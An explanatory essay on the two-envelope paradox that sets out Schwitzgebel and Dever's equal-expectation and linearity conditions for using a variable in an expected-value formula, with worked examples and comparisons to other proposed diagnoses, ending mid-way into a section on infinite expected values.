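# Schwitzgebel and Dever on the Two-Envelope Paradox: When a Variable May Stand in an Expected-Value Formula

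## The two envelopes and the argument for switching

The two-envelope paradox, or exchange paradox, is a puzzle in probability theory and in decision theory, the study of how a rational person should choose under uncertainty. Someone puts money into two envelopes that look alike, with twice as much in one as in the other. You pick one at random and may then swap it for the other. Nothing you know favours either envelope, so swapping should make no difference. Yet a short calculation whose steps all look correct gives the other envelope an expected value 25 percent higher than the amount in yours. Almost everyone who writes about the puzzle agrees that the calculation contains a mistake, but they disagree about where it is.

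In *The Two Envelope Paradox and Using Variables Within the Expectation Formula*, Schwitzgebel and Dever (2008) argue that the error lies in how the calculation uses a variable, the letter that stands for the unknown sum in your envelope. They work with the closed version of the puzzle, in which you have to decide whether to switch before looking inside either envelope.

### The argument line by line

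Call the envelope in your hand A and the other one B. The switching argument then runs as follows.

1. Let X be the amount in A.
2. You picked at random, so the probability that A holds less is 1/2, and the probability that A holds more is also 1/2.
3. If A holds less, B contains 2X.
4. If A holds more, B contains X/2.
5. So the expected value of B is (1/2)(2X) + (1/2)(X/2) = X + X/4 = 1.25X.
6. Since 1.25X is more than X, you should switch.

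The argument for switching is appealing partly because of a comparison with ordinary gambling. Since double or nothing on a fair coin is a fair bet, double or half should be better than fair, as Schwitzgebel and Dever remark.

X is a random variable, a quantity whose value depends on which possibility is actual. This is so even though the sum in the envelope is fixed, because probabilities can describe one person's uncertainty about a fixed sum just as well as they can describe a repeated game. The statistician Gill (2020), in *Anna Karenina and The Two Envelopes Problem*, points out that the mathematics is identical either way. The expected value of a random variable, E(X), is the average of its possible values, each weighted by its probability. A raffle ticket with a 1/4 chance of paying $10 and a 3/4 chance of paying nothing has an expected value of $2.50, which is what such tickets pay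 on average over a long run.

Line 5 finds an expected value by splitting the situation into cases. "A holds less" and "A holds more" form a partition, a set of events of which exactly one must occur. For each event there is a conditional expectation: E(B | A holds less), for example, is the expected amount in B on the supposition that A holds less. The rule for putting the cases back together is

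E(B) = P(A holds less) × E(B | A holds less) + P(A holds more) × E(B | A holds more).

Nobody disputes this rule. Line 5 applies it by writing 1/2 for each probability, 2X for the first conditional expectation and X/2 for the second.

Suppose you have switched, and let Y be the amount in B. Envelope A contains 2Y or Y/2, with probability 1/2 each, so by the same reasoning A's expected value is 1.25Y and you should switch back. In the last four steps of Gill's twelve-step version of the argument, you swap, swap again, and conclude that a rational person would keep swapping forever and never open an envelope. The two results are also inconsistent, because if B's expected value is 1.25 times A's and A's is 1.25 times B's, then A's is 1.5625 times itself, which is impossible for any finite amount above zero.

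The apparent advantage of switching disappears if we use a different variable. Let S be the smaller of the two amounts, so that the larger is 2S. Envelope A contains S with probability 1/2 and 2S with probability 1/2, so its expected value is (1/2)S + (1/2)(2S) = 1.5S. The expected value of B is also 1.5S. If you switch, you are equally likely to gain S or lose S, so you have no reason to prefer either envelope. This calculation is sound, but it doesn't show what is wrong with the first one.

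### An example with three pairs

With specific amounts, we can work out every average by hand and compare it with what the formula gives. Suppose the two envelopes contain $1 and $2, $2 and $4, or $4 and $8, each with probability 1/3, and you then pick one envelope at random. There are six equally likely cases.

| Pair | In A | In B | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1 and $2 | $1 | $2 | 1/6 |
| $1 and $2 | $2 | $1 | 1/6 |
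| $2 and $4 | $2 | $4 | 1/6 |
| $2 and $4 | $4 | $2 | 1/6 |
| $4 and $8 | $4 | $8 | 1/6 |
| $4 and $8 | $8 | $4 | 1/6 |

Two of the six cases put $2 in A and two put $4 there, so the probabilities for A are 1/6 for $1, 1/3 for $2, 1/3 for $4 and 1/6 for $8. The average is (1 + 2 + 2 + 4 + 4 + 8)/6 = 21/6, or $3.50. The column for B contains the same six numbers in another order, so B is also worth $3.50. The sound calculation gives the same result. The smaller amount S averages (1 + 2 + 4)/3 = 7/3 dollars (about $2.33), and one and a half times 7/3 is 3.5.

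With $3.50 as the expected value of X, the switching formula gives 1.25 × $3.50 = $4.375 for B. That can't be right. The three pairs contain totals of $3, $6 and $12, an average of $7 per pair, but $3.50 plus $4.375 is $7.875, which is 87.5 cents too much.

Correctly applied, the rule for combining cases shows no expected gain from switching. When A holds less, B contains $2, $4 or $8 with equal probability, so its conditional expectation is $4.67. When A holds more, B contains $1, $2 or $4 with equal probability, so its conditional expectation is $2.33. The two cases are equally likely, so B's overall expectation is $3.50, the same as A's. If we substitute $3.50 for X, line 5 uses $7 instead of $4.67 for the first case and $1.75 instead of $2.33 for the second. The overestimate is larger than the underestimate, so the two errors don't cancel.

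### Neckties, cards and envelopes

The puzzle had earlier versions without envelopes. In *Mathematical Recreations* the Belgian mathematician Maurice Kraitchik described two people who bet on which of them has the finer necktie. The winner must give his tie to the loser, and each of them reasons that he may lose a tie whose worth he knows but may also win a better one. Kraitchik then restated the bet with purses of pennies. Gill knew the necktie puzzle from the 1953 edition and was unsure whether it had appeared earlier. The economist Barry Nalebuff (1989), in *The Other Person's Envelope is Always Greener*, dates it to 1942. According to a review from the Mathematical Association of America, the book first came out that year and its contents have hardly changed since. A related puzzle appears in the mathematician J. E. Littlewood's *A Mathematician's Miscellany* (1953), which credits it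 to the physicist Erwin Schrödinger. It uses an endless pack in which 10ⁿ cards have the number n on one side and n + 1 on the other. A referee holds up a random card between two players, each of whom sees one side, and the player who sees the lower number wins. Whatever number a player sees (apart from the lowest), the hidden one is ten times as likely to be one higher as one lower, so both players "should" bet on themselves. Littlewood called the pack a "monstrous hypothesis", and no proper probability distribution corresponds to drawing a card from it at random. Martin Gardner, the popular mathematics writer, took up Kraitchik's game in *Aha! Gotcha* (1982). In a passage that Nalebuff quotes, he tried to explain the mistake in the two players' reasoning but admitted that he had been "unable to find a way to make this clear". Nalebuff set the envelope puzzle for readers of the *Journal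 of Economic Perspectives* in spring 1988 and discussed their answers the following year. According to Gill, Nalebuff got it from the economist Hal Varian, who got it from the statistician Sandy Zabell, who had heard it from Steve Budrys of the Odesta corporation.

### Looking first

In Nalebuff's column, both players look privately at their own money before deciding whether to trade. This open version is a different problem, as the three pairs show. If you open A and find $8, B must contain $4 and you should keep A. If you find $1, B must contain $2 and you should switch. If you find $2, B is equally likely to contain $1 or $4, which averages $2.50, and if you find $4, B averages $5. For those two middle amounts, the 25 percent gain is real. A player who looks, and switches on everything except $8, takes home about $4.17 on average instead of $3.50.

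A player who looks but switches whatever the amount loses that advantage. The average gains from switching on $1, $2 and $4 are $1, $0.50 and $1. Weighted by their probabilities, these gains add up to about 67 cents, which is canceled by the $4 loss on finding $8, since that happens one time in six.

Schwitzgebel and Dever accept the usual view of the open version, that whether to switch depends on the amount you see. Only peculiar distributions, those with an infinite expected value, make switching look better whatever the amount. They complain that much of the literature has focused on the open version and left the closed one without a proper diagnosis. In the closed version you see no amount, so the argument uses the variable X instead, and it depends entirely on how X may be used in the expected-value formula.

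### What a diagnosis has to explain

A solution must explain what is wrong with the argument for switching, not just prove that switching is pointless. The calculation with S already proves that, and Schwitzgebel and Dever themselves call the existence of such a calculation "old news". Kraitchik, too, had argued correctly that the purse game favours neither player, but Gardner complained that this did not show where the players' reasoning failed. Many of Nalebuff's readers argued similarly that the two envelopes contain some fixed total, that you hold one third or two thirds of it with equal probability, and that each envelope is therefore worth half the total. Nalebuff replied that this explains why nobody should trade before the envelopes are opened but does not address the proposed reasoning for trading. Gill also wants a solution to explain what is wrong with the argument itself, although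 he doubts that there is a single faulty step.

A diagnosis must also allow for cases where the formula is correct. In *The Two Envelope Paradox*, a simplified account of their view, Schwitzgebel and Dever observe that line 5 is essentially the calculation you would make for a coin flip that either doubles or halves your money. The calculation is correct for that bet. Nalebuff's column contains a version of the puzzle built this way. You put some money into an envelope for a player named Ali, then toss a coin out of sight and put either double or half that amount into a second envelope for a player named Baba.

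Suppose Ali has envelope A, which contains $1, $2, $4 or $8 with the same probabilities as before (1/6, 1/3, 1/3, 1/6), and both envelopes stay shut. A's expected value is still $3.50. The coin makes B equally likely to contain 2X or X/2, where X is the amount in A, so B's expected value really is 1.25 × $3.50 = $4.375, and Ali should want to swap. The same argument for swapping back fails because it would make A worth 1.25 × $4.375, or about $5.47. A is worth only $3.50, so Ali should keep B after swapping.

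In the original puzzle, envelope A has the same possible contents with the same probabilities as in Ali's case, and the chance that it holds less is again 1/2. Lines 1 to 4 are true in both cases, apart from the reason line 2 gives for the equal chances. Yet line 5 is true for Ali and false for you. So line 5 doesn't follow from lines 1 to 4 without a further premise, one that holds for the coin toss but not for the random choice between two filled envelopes. An objection that would apply equally to Ali, such as a general ban on letting a letter stand for an unknown sum, can't be the right one.

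This kind of calculation also works in cases other than the coin toss. Schwitzgebel and Dever imagine a mugger about to rob Mary when somebody else comes round the corner, either Terri or Geri, with equal probability. Terri usually carries about half as much money as Mary, and Geri about twice as much. If X is what Mary has, the expected haul from letting her go and robbing the newcomer is (1/2)(X/2) + (1/2)(2X) = 1.25X, and this is a sensible way to work it out. The mugger doesn't need a list of every sum that might be in each purse, because the relations only have to hold on average.

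One could avoid the paradox by refusing all such shortcuts and going through the cases one at a time, as with the three pairs. Schwitzgebel and Dever report having met purists who think this is the only technically correct method. It is easy with six cases, but with Mary's purse, or almost any real decision, nobody has a list of the cases. So it helps to know when the shortcut is safe, which for Schwitzgebel and Dever depends mainly on whether X has the same expected value when A holds less as when A holds more.

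## Schwitzgebel and Dever's two conditions

Schwitzgebel and Dever (2008) compare the switching argument with a case in which nobody would make the same mistake, so that the fault is easier to see. An envelope contains $1, $2, $10 or $20, each with probability 1/4, and you choose between two wagers. Both pay the contents of the envelope, but Wager 1 pays double if the contents are $1 or $2, and Wager 2 pays double if they are $10 or $20.

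| In the envelope | Wager 1 pays | Wager 2 pays |
|---|---|---|
| $1 | $2 | $1 |
| $2 | $4 | $2 |
| $10 | $10 | $20 |
| $20 | $20 | $40 |

Wager 2, which doubles $10 or $20, is obviously better than Wager 1, which doubles $1 or $2. But if X is the amount in the envelope, either wager gives you a 1/2 chance of X and a 1/2 chance of 2X, so the formula gives 1.5X for both. Averaged over the four cases, Wager 1 is worth $36/4 = $9 and Wager 2 is worth $63/4 = $15.75. X has an expected value of $8.25, so 1.5X comes to $12.375, which is $3.375 too much for Wager 1 and $3.375 too little for Wager 2.

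The formula goes wrong because X averages $1.50 when the envelope holds one of the low amounts and $15 when it holds one of the high ones. For Wager 1, the X in "2X" averages $1.50 and the other X averages $15. Schwitzgebel and Dever liken adding them as if they were the same to comparing apples and oranges. The switching argument has the same flaw. X stands for the amount in A in both places, though you would expect less in A if you knew it was the envelope with less than if you knew it was the one with more.

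Many people who meet the puzzle say that X "isn't the same" in the two terms. When a reader suggested this in a comment on the blog post *The Two Envelope Paradox*, Schwitzgebel (2007) was sympathetic but replied that the key was what "not the same" means. In the paper, Schwitzgebel and Dever require X to have the same expected value in each term, but not necessarily the same actual value.

The mistake can also cost you money. In *Using Variables Within the Expectation Formula* (2004), an earlier draft of the paper, Schwitzgebel and Dever describe an envelope that contains $1, $2, $3 or $4 with equal probability. You can take $3.50, or open the envelope and receive double the contents if they are $1 or $2 and just the contents if they are $3 or $4. The formula again gives 1.5X, which is 1.5 × $2.50 = $3.75, so you open the envelope. But opening it is really worth (2 + 4 + 3 + 4)/4 = $3.25,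 so you should have taken the $3.50.

### The conditions and the proof

Let Y be the payoff whose expected value you want, and let A₁, A₂ and so on be the events of a partition (events, not envelopes). The equal-expectation condition is

E(X | Aᵢ) = E(X) for every event Aᵢ.

In other words, learning which event had occurred would not change the expected value of X. This condition is weaker than full independence between X and the events. The possible values of X and their spread may differ from one event to the next, as long as the average is the same.

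The linearity condition requires that in each event Y = mX + b, where m and b are fixed within an event but can differ between events. "Double the amount" means m = 2 and b = 0, and "two dollars more than the amount" means m = 1 and b = 2. "The amount squared" cannot be written in this form.

The proof starts from the rule for combining cases, which is E(Y) = Σ E(Y | Aᵢ)P(Aᵢ), where Σ tells you to add up over all the events. If you double a set of amounts and add a dollar to each, their average doubles and goes up by a dollar. The same holds for any linear function, so the linearity condition gives

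E(Y) = Σ [mᵢ E(X | Aᵢ) + bᵢ]P(Aᵢ).

This still contains a separate expectation of X for each event. By the equal-expectation condition they are all equal to E(X), and so

E(Y) = Σ [mᵢ E(X) + bᵢ]P(Aᵢ).

Only one unknown quantity is left, so you can collect the terms as in ordinary algebra and turn (1/2)X + (1/2)(2X) into 1.5X. Often you don't need to know E(X). If one option comes to 1.25X and another to X, the 1.25X option has the higher expected value whatever positive number E(X) is. The appendix to the draft proves that if one expression is n times another, the true expected values have the same ratio, and that if one expression is larger for every value of X, that option has the larger expected value. In the draft, Schwitzgebel and Dever assume that you want as much expected money as possible. If you were averse to risk, the ratios alone wouldn't be enough to choose between the options.

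Ackermans (2025), in *Four Formal Versions of The Two-Envelope Paradox*, proves a similar result for payoffs measured in an uncertain unit Z. If each payoff is a fixed multiple of Z within each event, and Z has the same finite, nonzero expectation in every event, then comparing the options in units of Z ranks them the same way as comparing them in money. This is the case where every b is zero. Ackermans also points out that a test on expectations alone depends on the partition, since any variable passes if you use a single event that covers everything. Even with that single event, the envelopes fail the requirement that B be linear in X value by value, because B is 2X in some cases and X/2 in others.

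### Back to the envelopes

In the example with three pairs, A averages (1 + 2 + 4)/3 = 7/3 dollars when it holds less than B and (2 + 4 + 8)/3 = 14/3 dollars when it holds more. Linearity holds because B contains 2X in one event and X/2 in the other. So the argument for switching violates only the equal-expectation condition.

The smaller amount, S, satisfies both conditions. You picked your envelope at random, so whether A holds the smaller or the larger amount doesn't affect the probability of any of the three pairs, and S averages 7/3 dollars either way. The payoffs, S and 2S, are linear in S. The total in the two envelopes, which Nalebuff's readers used, also satisfies both conditions because it is 3S.

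Gill proves that however the envelopes are filled, X, the amount in A, has a higher expected value when A holds more than B than when it holds less, provided the expected values are finite. Gill also calls Schwitzgebel and Dever's remark about what you would expect in A "perfectly correct". When A holds more, its average must be higher than B's. The two envelopes are interchangeable, so B's average when A holds more equals A's average when A holds less. A's average is therefore higher when A holds more, and because one envelope always holds twice as much as the other, it is exactly twice as high, as in the example.

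### Where the formula works

In Ali's case, a coin toss determines the amount in B but doesn't affect A. X therefore averages $3.50 whether the coin lands heads or tails, and both conditions hold. The argument for swapping back uses the amount in B as its variable, which averages $7 on heads and $1.75 on tails. So the calculation for swapping meets the equal-expectation condition and the one for swapping back does not, although the two have the same form. In the draft, Schwitzgebel and Dever give this explanation for a wager of the same kind, in which you may stake a sealed envelope on a double-or-half coin flip.

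They then change the wager so that the contents of the envelope depend on what you do. If you decline to bet, it will contain an odd number of cents, and if you accept, an even number. You have no reason to expect more money in one case than in the other. Before you choose, there is no fact about which sum X refers to, so X can't just be a name for a fixed number. But the calculation still works, because it requires only that X have the same expected value whether you accept or decline, and whether the coin lands heads or tails.

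The mugging case is looser still. X is the amount in Mary's purse, and the events are that Terri comes round the corner and that Geri does. The equal-expectation condition holds as long as Mary carries the same amount on average whether Terri or Geri turns up, which the story assumes. Linearity requires only that Terri have half as much as Mary on average, and Geri twice as much, so Schwitzgebel and Dever allow individual amounts that don't fit those ratios. Terri might always have $101.23 when Mary has $84.57, and Geri might sometimes have the same as Mary and sometimes four times as much, but never exactly twice. Schwitzgebel's blog post has another example with the same structure. You can have a gift from person A, or flip a coin to decide whether your gift comes from B or from C. If you think A would on average give twice as much as B and half as much as C, flipping the coin is the better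 choice.

The mugging case doesn't satisfy the linearity condition in the 2004 draft, which requires Y to equal mX + b for every outcome in the event. The 2008 paper requires the relation only between the averages, so that E(Y | Aᵢ) = mᵢE(X | Aᵢ) + bᵢ. The later version is better, since this is all the proof uses. But "half as much on average" must then mean that one average is half the other, and an average ratio of one half doesn't guarantee that. Suppose Mary has $10 or $100 with equal probability, and Terri has $10 when Mary has $10 and nothing when Mary has $100. The ratio of Terri's money to Mary's is 1 or 0, which averages one half, but Terri averages $5 and Mary averages $55.

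Schwitzgebel and Dever use the card wagers as an example of a calculation that only a condition as weak as theirs would allow. You toss a fair coin. If it lands heads, you draw one of three cards, numbered 0, 2 and 4. If it lands tails, you draw one of two cards, numbered 1 and 3. Wager 3 pays half the number on the card on heads, and the number plus 2 on tails. Wager 4 pays 70 percent of the number plus 1 on heads, and 70 percent of the number on tails.

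| Coin | Card | Probability | Wager 3 pays | Wager 4 pays |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heads | 0 | 1/6 | $0 | $1.00 |
| Heads | 2 | 1/6 | $1 | $2.40 |
| Heads | 4 | 1/6 | $2 | $3.80 |
| Tails | 1 | 1/4 | $3 | $0.70 |
| Tails | 3 | 1/4 | $5 | $2.10 |

Let X be the number on the card. X averages 2 on heads and 2 on tails, and every payoff is linear in X. Wager 3 is worth (1/2)(0.5X) + (1/2)(X + 2) = 0.75X + 1, and Wager 4 is worth (1/2)(0.7X + 1) + (1/2)(0.7X) = 0.7X + 0.5. You can therefore see that Wager 3 is better without putting in a number for X. When X is 2, the wagers are worth $2.50 and $1.90, the same values you get from the five rows of the table.

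The heads deck and the tails deck have no numbers in common, so if you knew the value of X, you would know how the coin had landed. A rule that required even odds for every value of X, such as the one Jackson, Menzies and Oppy propose, would therefore rule out the calculation. The shortcut saves little work with five cards, but it would take no more work with five hundred, as long as the two decks had the same average.

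### When the payoff isn't linear

Equal expectations in the two events are not enough if the formula is not linear in X. Schwitzgebel and Dever show this in the draft with an envelope that contains $10 if a coin lands heads, and either $0 or $20 with equal probability if it lands tails. The amount in the envelope, X, averages $10 in both events. You can choose between a wager that pays X on heads and X² on tails, and one that pays X² on heads and X on tails. The formula gives 0.5X + 0.5X² for both, which is $55 when X is 10. This is correct for the second wager, but the first is worth half of $10 plus half of the average of $0 and $400, or $105.

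On tails, the square of the average is 100, while the average of the squares is 200. On heads, the two are equal because the amount is always $10. If the wagers doubled the amount and added a dollar instead of squaring it, both would be worth $15.50, and the formula would correctly rank them equal.

The formula still gives the wrong value when X is fully independent of the coin. In a note, Schwitzgebel and Dever put $0 or $20 in the envelope however the coin lands, so the amounts have the same distribution in both events. The formula still gives $55, but both wagers are now worth $105.

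### How large the error is

The proof can be taken one step further than its authors take it, to find the size of the error when the equal-expectation condition fails. Suppose the payoffs are linear. Treat the multiplier m as a random variable in its own right, which takes the value mᵢ when event Aᵢ occurs, and treat b the same way. The true expected value is then E(Y) = E(mX) + E(b). The shortcut formula averages the multipliers first and applies the result to X, which gives E(m)E(X) + E(b). The difference between them is

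E(mX) − E(m)E(X),

which is the definition of the covariance of m and X. Covariance measures how far two quantities move together. It is positive if one tends to be high when the other is high, and negative if one tends to be high when the other is low.

In the example with three pairs, m is 2 when A holds less and 1/2 when A holds more, so E(m) = 1.25. E(X) is $3.50, and E(mX) is the expected value of B, also $3.50. The covariance is $3.50 − $4.375 = −$0.875. It is negative because m tends to be 2 when A holds little and 1/2 when A holds a lot. The switching formula leaves out this term and so overvalues B by 87.5 cents, which is the whole apparent gain from switching. The two envelopes have the same expected value however they are filled, so if that value is finite, the covariance is always minus a quarter of it. In the opening example, the covariance is −$3.375 for Wager 1, which doubles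 the low amounts, and +$3.375 for Wager 2, which doubles the high ones.

Once the payoffs are linear, the formula requires only that the covariance be zero. Equal expectations are sufficient for this but not necessary, because the covariance is also zero if the multiplier is the same in every event. Wager 4 pays 70 percent of the number on the card whether the coin lands heads or tails, and only the added dollar depends on the coin. If you replaced the tails cards with 100 and 300, X would average 2 on heads and 200 on tails, and 0.7X + 0.5 would still be exactly right, though the formula for Wager 3 would be badly wrong. With three or more events, the covariance can also happen to be zero even when both the multipliers and the expectations vary. If X averages 1, 2 and 3 in three equally likely events with multipliers 2, 1 and 2, then E(mX) and E(m)E(X) are both 10/3.

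Schwitzgebel and Dever object that other people's rules forbid reasonable calculations, but their own rule does too if you read it as a ban. I don't think this weakens their diagnosis of the paradox.

 With only two events the covariance is

P(A₁) × P(A₂) × (m₁ − m₂) × [E(X | A₁) − E(X | A₂)],

and if the multipliers differ, as 2 and 1/2 do, this is zero only when the two expectations are equal. For the envelopes, then, the equal-expectation condition is exactly what the switching argument needs and lacks.

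As an exception, the draft allows X to have a different expectation in an event where the payoff doesn't depend on X. Suppose an envelope contains $10 if a coin lands heads and $100 if it lands tails, and an offer pays triple the contents on heads and nothing on tails. The offer is worth $15, and the formula gives 1.5X. That is correct if X stands for $10, its average on heads, but the overall average of $55 would give $82.50. You also can't compare this 1.5X with the X you would get by keeping the envelope, because that X stands for $55. The appendix to the draft avoids the problem by averaging separately over each part of the partition.

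### Origins and assumptions

Dever showed Schwitzgebel the puzzle in 1993, when both were graduate students, and they worked out the outlines of their answer that year with help from people in the philosophy department at Berkeley. They say in the 2008 paper that they "don't claim to be presenting a novel or profound mathematical result". That seems right, since every step of the proof is elementary. They do claim to have newly identified the feature that separates the bad calculation from the good one.

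They also assume that the amounts are finite. Langtry had questioned whether X has an expected value, and Schwitzgebel and Dever answer by suggesting that you imagine having a small degree of confidence in every amount from one cent to $20 trillion, and none in any other. According to the draft, you don't have to know where the limit lies to see that the coin-flip reasoning is sound and the reasoning for swapping back is not. But the expected value must have some limit. If A's expectation were infinite both when it holds less and when it holds more, the two expectations would count as equal and X would pass the test. Ackermans makes this point about a very similar condition.

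## How other diagnoses compare

Schwitzgebel and Dever write in their 2004 draft that Jackson, Menzies and Oppy (1994) gave the most frequently cited answer to the closed version. Under their rule, you may write (1/2)(2X) + (1/2)(X/2) only if, for every amount that A might contain, B is equally likely to contain double that amount and half of it. The example with three pairs breaks this rule because B must contain double when A contains the smallest amount, and half when A contains the largest.

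| In A | Probability | Chance that B has double | Average in B | Average gain from switching | Gain times probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $1 | 1/6 | 1 | $2.00 | +$1.00 | +1/6 |
| $2 | 1/3 | 1/2 | $2.50 | +$0.50 | +1/6 |
| $4 | 1/3 | 1/2 | $5.00 | +$1.00 | +1/3 |
| $8 | 1/6 | 0 | $4.00 | −$4.00 | −2/3 |

The last column adds up to zero, because the loss at $8 cancels the three gains.

Clark and Shackel (2000), in *The Two-Envelope Paradox*, show that gains and losses cancel like this whenever there is a largest possible amount. No way of filling the envelopes could satisfy the even-odds rule. If the odds were even at every amount, each pair would be as likely as the pair with twice as much money, so there would be infinitely many equally likely pairs, and their probabilities couldn't add up to 1. Gill proves more generally that whether A holds the smaller amount is never independent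 of the amount in A.

This is another way of describing the fact that Schwitzgebel and Dever point to. If you read the switching argument amount by amount, 2X and X/2 are the right contents for B, but the probabilities of 1/2 are wrong. If you read it event by event, the probabilities are right, but the argument uses the wrong averages for X. Gill thinks nobody can tell which calculation the argument's imaginary author meant to do, so he denies that the argument has a single faulty step. He finds the event-by-event reading "very far fetched", though he names Schwitzgebel and Dever as the clearest exponents of the diagnosis that goes with it.

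The two rules give different results in other cases. Requiring even odds at every amount would rule out the calculations for Mary's mugger and the card wagers, which are correct. But if a calculation passes this stricter test, you would still accept its result after looking. By contrast, Wager 3 in the card case is better on average, but if you saw a 0, a 2 or a 4, you would know that the coin had landed heads and would prefer Wager 4. The equal-expectation condition guarantees only the average over all the cases, which is enough for someone who has to decide before looking.

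Schwitzgebel and Dever reject two other strict rules. Jeffrey (1995) allows the substitution only when X is a true constant. Taken literally, this rule would forbid even the sound calculation that gives 1.5S, because the smaller amount S can be $1, $2 or $4 in the example. Priest and Restall (2003) require X to have the same actual value in both events. S meets this requirement because the smaller amount is the same whichever envelope you picked, but the card wagers don't, because the two decks have no numbers in common. Schwitzgebel and Dever reply that their proof needs neither restriction and that the rules needlessly exclude convenient calculations.

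### How the amount is described

Other philosophers look for the fault in what X means. Langtry (2004), in *The Classical and Maximin Versions of the Two-Envelope Paradox*, argues that X is ambiguous. It can name the particular sum in your envelope, or it can state a condition that many sums could meet, just as "the Prime Minister" can pick out a particular person or state a condition that different people meet at different times. If X names a particular sum, line 5 can't be true, because an expected value depends on what you know and you don't know what that sum is. For example, if nobody knows the size of a lottery prize, a ticket isn't worth a hundred times as much when the prize turns out to be $10,000 as when it turns out to be $100.

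Langtry also has a version of the puzzle without probabilities. Suppose you follow the maximin rule and take the option whose worst outcome is best. If A contains x, keeping it gives you x and switching might give you only x/2, so you should keep A. If B contains y, switching gives you y and keeping A might give you only y/2, so you should switch. With the three pairs, the worst outcome is $1 either way. The argument for keeping A fails because x is at least $2 whenever B contains x/2, whereas the x you keep could be $1.

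Maximin uses no expected values, so the equal-expectation condition can't explain this mistake. A similar condition, that X must have the same minimum in every event, can explain it. The amount in A has a minimum of $1 when A holds less and $2 when it holds more. The smaller amount has a minimum of $1 in both events, and using it as X gives the right answer.

Langtry concludes that with so little information neither option has an expected value, whereas Schwitzgebel and Dever ask you to imagine some degree of confidence in each amount. *The Two-Envelope Paradox Resolved with Imprecise Probabilities* (2025), published in *Analysis*, represents your beliefs as a set of probability functions consistent with the evidence and concludes that you should at first be indifferent between the envelopes. This fits the equal-expectation diagnosis, because the expected gain from switching is zero under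 any function that treats the envelopes alike and gives them a finite expected value.

Horgan (2000) proposes that you must state outcomes in "epistemically rigid designators", expressions that pick out the same thing in every possibility you consider open, such as "$2" but not "the amount in A". Fusco (2024), in *Diagonal decision theory*, objects that this rule is too restrictive, because someone who wakes up without knowing what day it is could no longer reason about "today". Read that way, the rule would also exclude "the smaller amount", and therefore the sound calculation that uses it.

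Mahtani refines Horgan's idea in the book *The Objects of Credence* (2024). Mahtani starts from the point, summarised in *Precis of The Objects of Credence* (2024), that your confidence in something can depend on the name you use for it. Tom may be confident that George Orwell is a writer and doubt that Eric Blair is, if he doesn't know that they are the same man. Mahtani argues that the same is true of the outcomes in a decision table, a grid with a row for each option and a column for each event. The resulting rule, "sameness of expectation", requires you to describe each outcome so that its expected value is the same under every event, which "the amount in A" fails to do.

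Mahtani's rule is very close to the condition that Schwitzgebel and Dever published sixteen years earlier. Unlike theirs, it needs no separate linearity condition if you apply it to the outcomes exactly as the table describes them, because "the amount squared" then has to pass too. In the earlier examples with squared amounts, the rule rejects the envelope that holds $10 on heads and $0 or $20 on tails, because the square averages more on tails. It accepts the envelope that holds $0 or $20 however the coin lands. The table then gives the correct $105 for either wager, provided you average the squares rather than square the average.

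Fusco offers an alternative based on diagonalization, a method from the philosopher Robert Stalnaker. When a word such as "he" or "today" would refer to different things in different possible situations, you evaluate the sentence in each situation using the reference the word has there. Fusco restates keeping A as "I get the envelope I actually have" and switching as "I get the envelope I don't actually have". Let x be the smaller amount. Keeping A is worth x in the situation where you hold the envelope with less and 2x in the situation where you hold the other. Switching is worth 2x in the first situation and x in the second, so both options have an expected value of 1.5x.

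Mahtani (2024) answers in *Replies to commentators* that you do know what "the envelope I actually have" refers to, because it's the one in your hand. You can understand those words without knowing how much money the envelope contains, just as you can without knowing its weight. This reply seems right. Also, because x already stands for the smaller amount, Fusco's calculation is the familiar one with S. It gives the right answer but doesn't explain why you may use S and not the amount in A.

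### A unit that changes size

Ackermans thinks the paradox can be diagnosed without the philosophy of language. He treats X, the amount in A, as a unit of measurement. In that unit, A always contains exactly 1, and B contains 2 or 1/2 with equal probability, which averages 1.25. That average is correct, but it is a mistake to conclude that B is worth more money, because the unit is worth less on average when B contains two units than when it contains half of one. In the example with three pairs, the unit averages $2.33 in the first case and $4.67 in the second.

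A unit can vary without causing trouble, as the dollar does when its value changes and people can usually still reckon in it. Ackermans therefore looks for a test of when a varying unit is safe, and he thinks Mahtani's rule comes close. He raises the objection about partitions mentioned earlier, that any description passes if the table has a single column. Conversely, if each of the six cases has its own column, even the smaller amount fails, because it is $1 in some columns and $2 or $4 in others.

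His replacement, "ratio commensurability", is the condition on an uncertain unit Z described earlier. It requires at least one partition in which A/Z and B/Z are constant within each event and Z has the same finite, nonzero expected value in every event. The total in the two envelopes meets this condition.

The amount in A cannot have the same average in every event, however you partition the cases. B/A must be constant within each event, so no event can mix cases where A holds less than B with cases where A holds more. If A had the same average in every event, its average over all the cases where it holds less would equal its average over all the cases where it holds more, but those two averages differ.

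Ratio commensurability doesn't cover the card wagers, because the number plus 2 isn't a fixed multiple of the number. It also doesn't cover the mugging, where the ratios hold only on average. Ackermans presents it as a sufficient condition, so these cases don't make it wrong, but Schwitzgebel and Dever's conditions cover more cases. The choice of partition doesn't cause errors under their conditions, because their proof works for any partition that meets both. If a single event covers every possibility, B has the same average as A, so the multiplier is 1 and the formula correctly shows no gain.

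X could also be a fixed but unknown sum, as in one of Langtry's readings. That leaves only two possibilities, that B contains double the sum or half of it. Ackermans calls this an "impoverished sample space" and accepts that within it B has an expected value of 1.25x. But this model leaves out your uncertainty about how much A contains, which matters because the amount you gain or lose by switching depends on it. If $1 is the least that A could contain and $200 the most, switching gains you $1 when A contains $1 and loses you $100 when A contains $200. In other cases, leaving out some of your uncertainty is often harmless. For example, you can estimate the probability that the President of the European Commission is a woman without considering who the president might be.

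In a passage that Ackermans quotes, Gill says that people invented formal probability theory for puzzles like this, and that philosophers who work on this one without knowing the elementary theory are "largely wasting their own time". *The Relentless Two-Envelope Conundrum* (2026) also blames a misuse of formal probability. In the formal theory, an expected value is a number, not a letter such as x. If you know that the envelopes contain $50 and $100, the expected value of envelope A is $75, even though A can't contain $75.

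Ackermans replies that this refutes only the most naive version of the argument. The versions about varying units and impoverished sample spaces can also be stated formally, and they raise questions about when such reasoning is safe. But he concedes that informal diagnoses are confusing and incomplete, and wonders whether people should simply let expected values be numbers. The case of Ali supports his reply, because 1.25X is the right answer there, and a diagnosis should explain why.

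### Infinite expected values

The equal-expectation condition doesn't help if the expected values are infinite. Clark and Shackel give an example from Broome (1995) in which the smaller amount is 2ⁿ dollars with probability 2ⁿ/3ⁿ⁺¹, for n = 0, 1, 2, and so on. It is $1 with probability 1/3, $2 with probability 2/9, $4 with probability 4/27, and so on, and the probabilities add up to 1.

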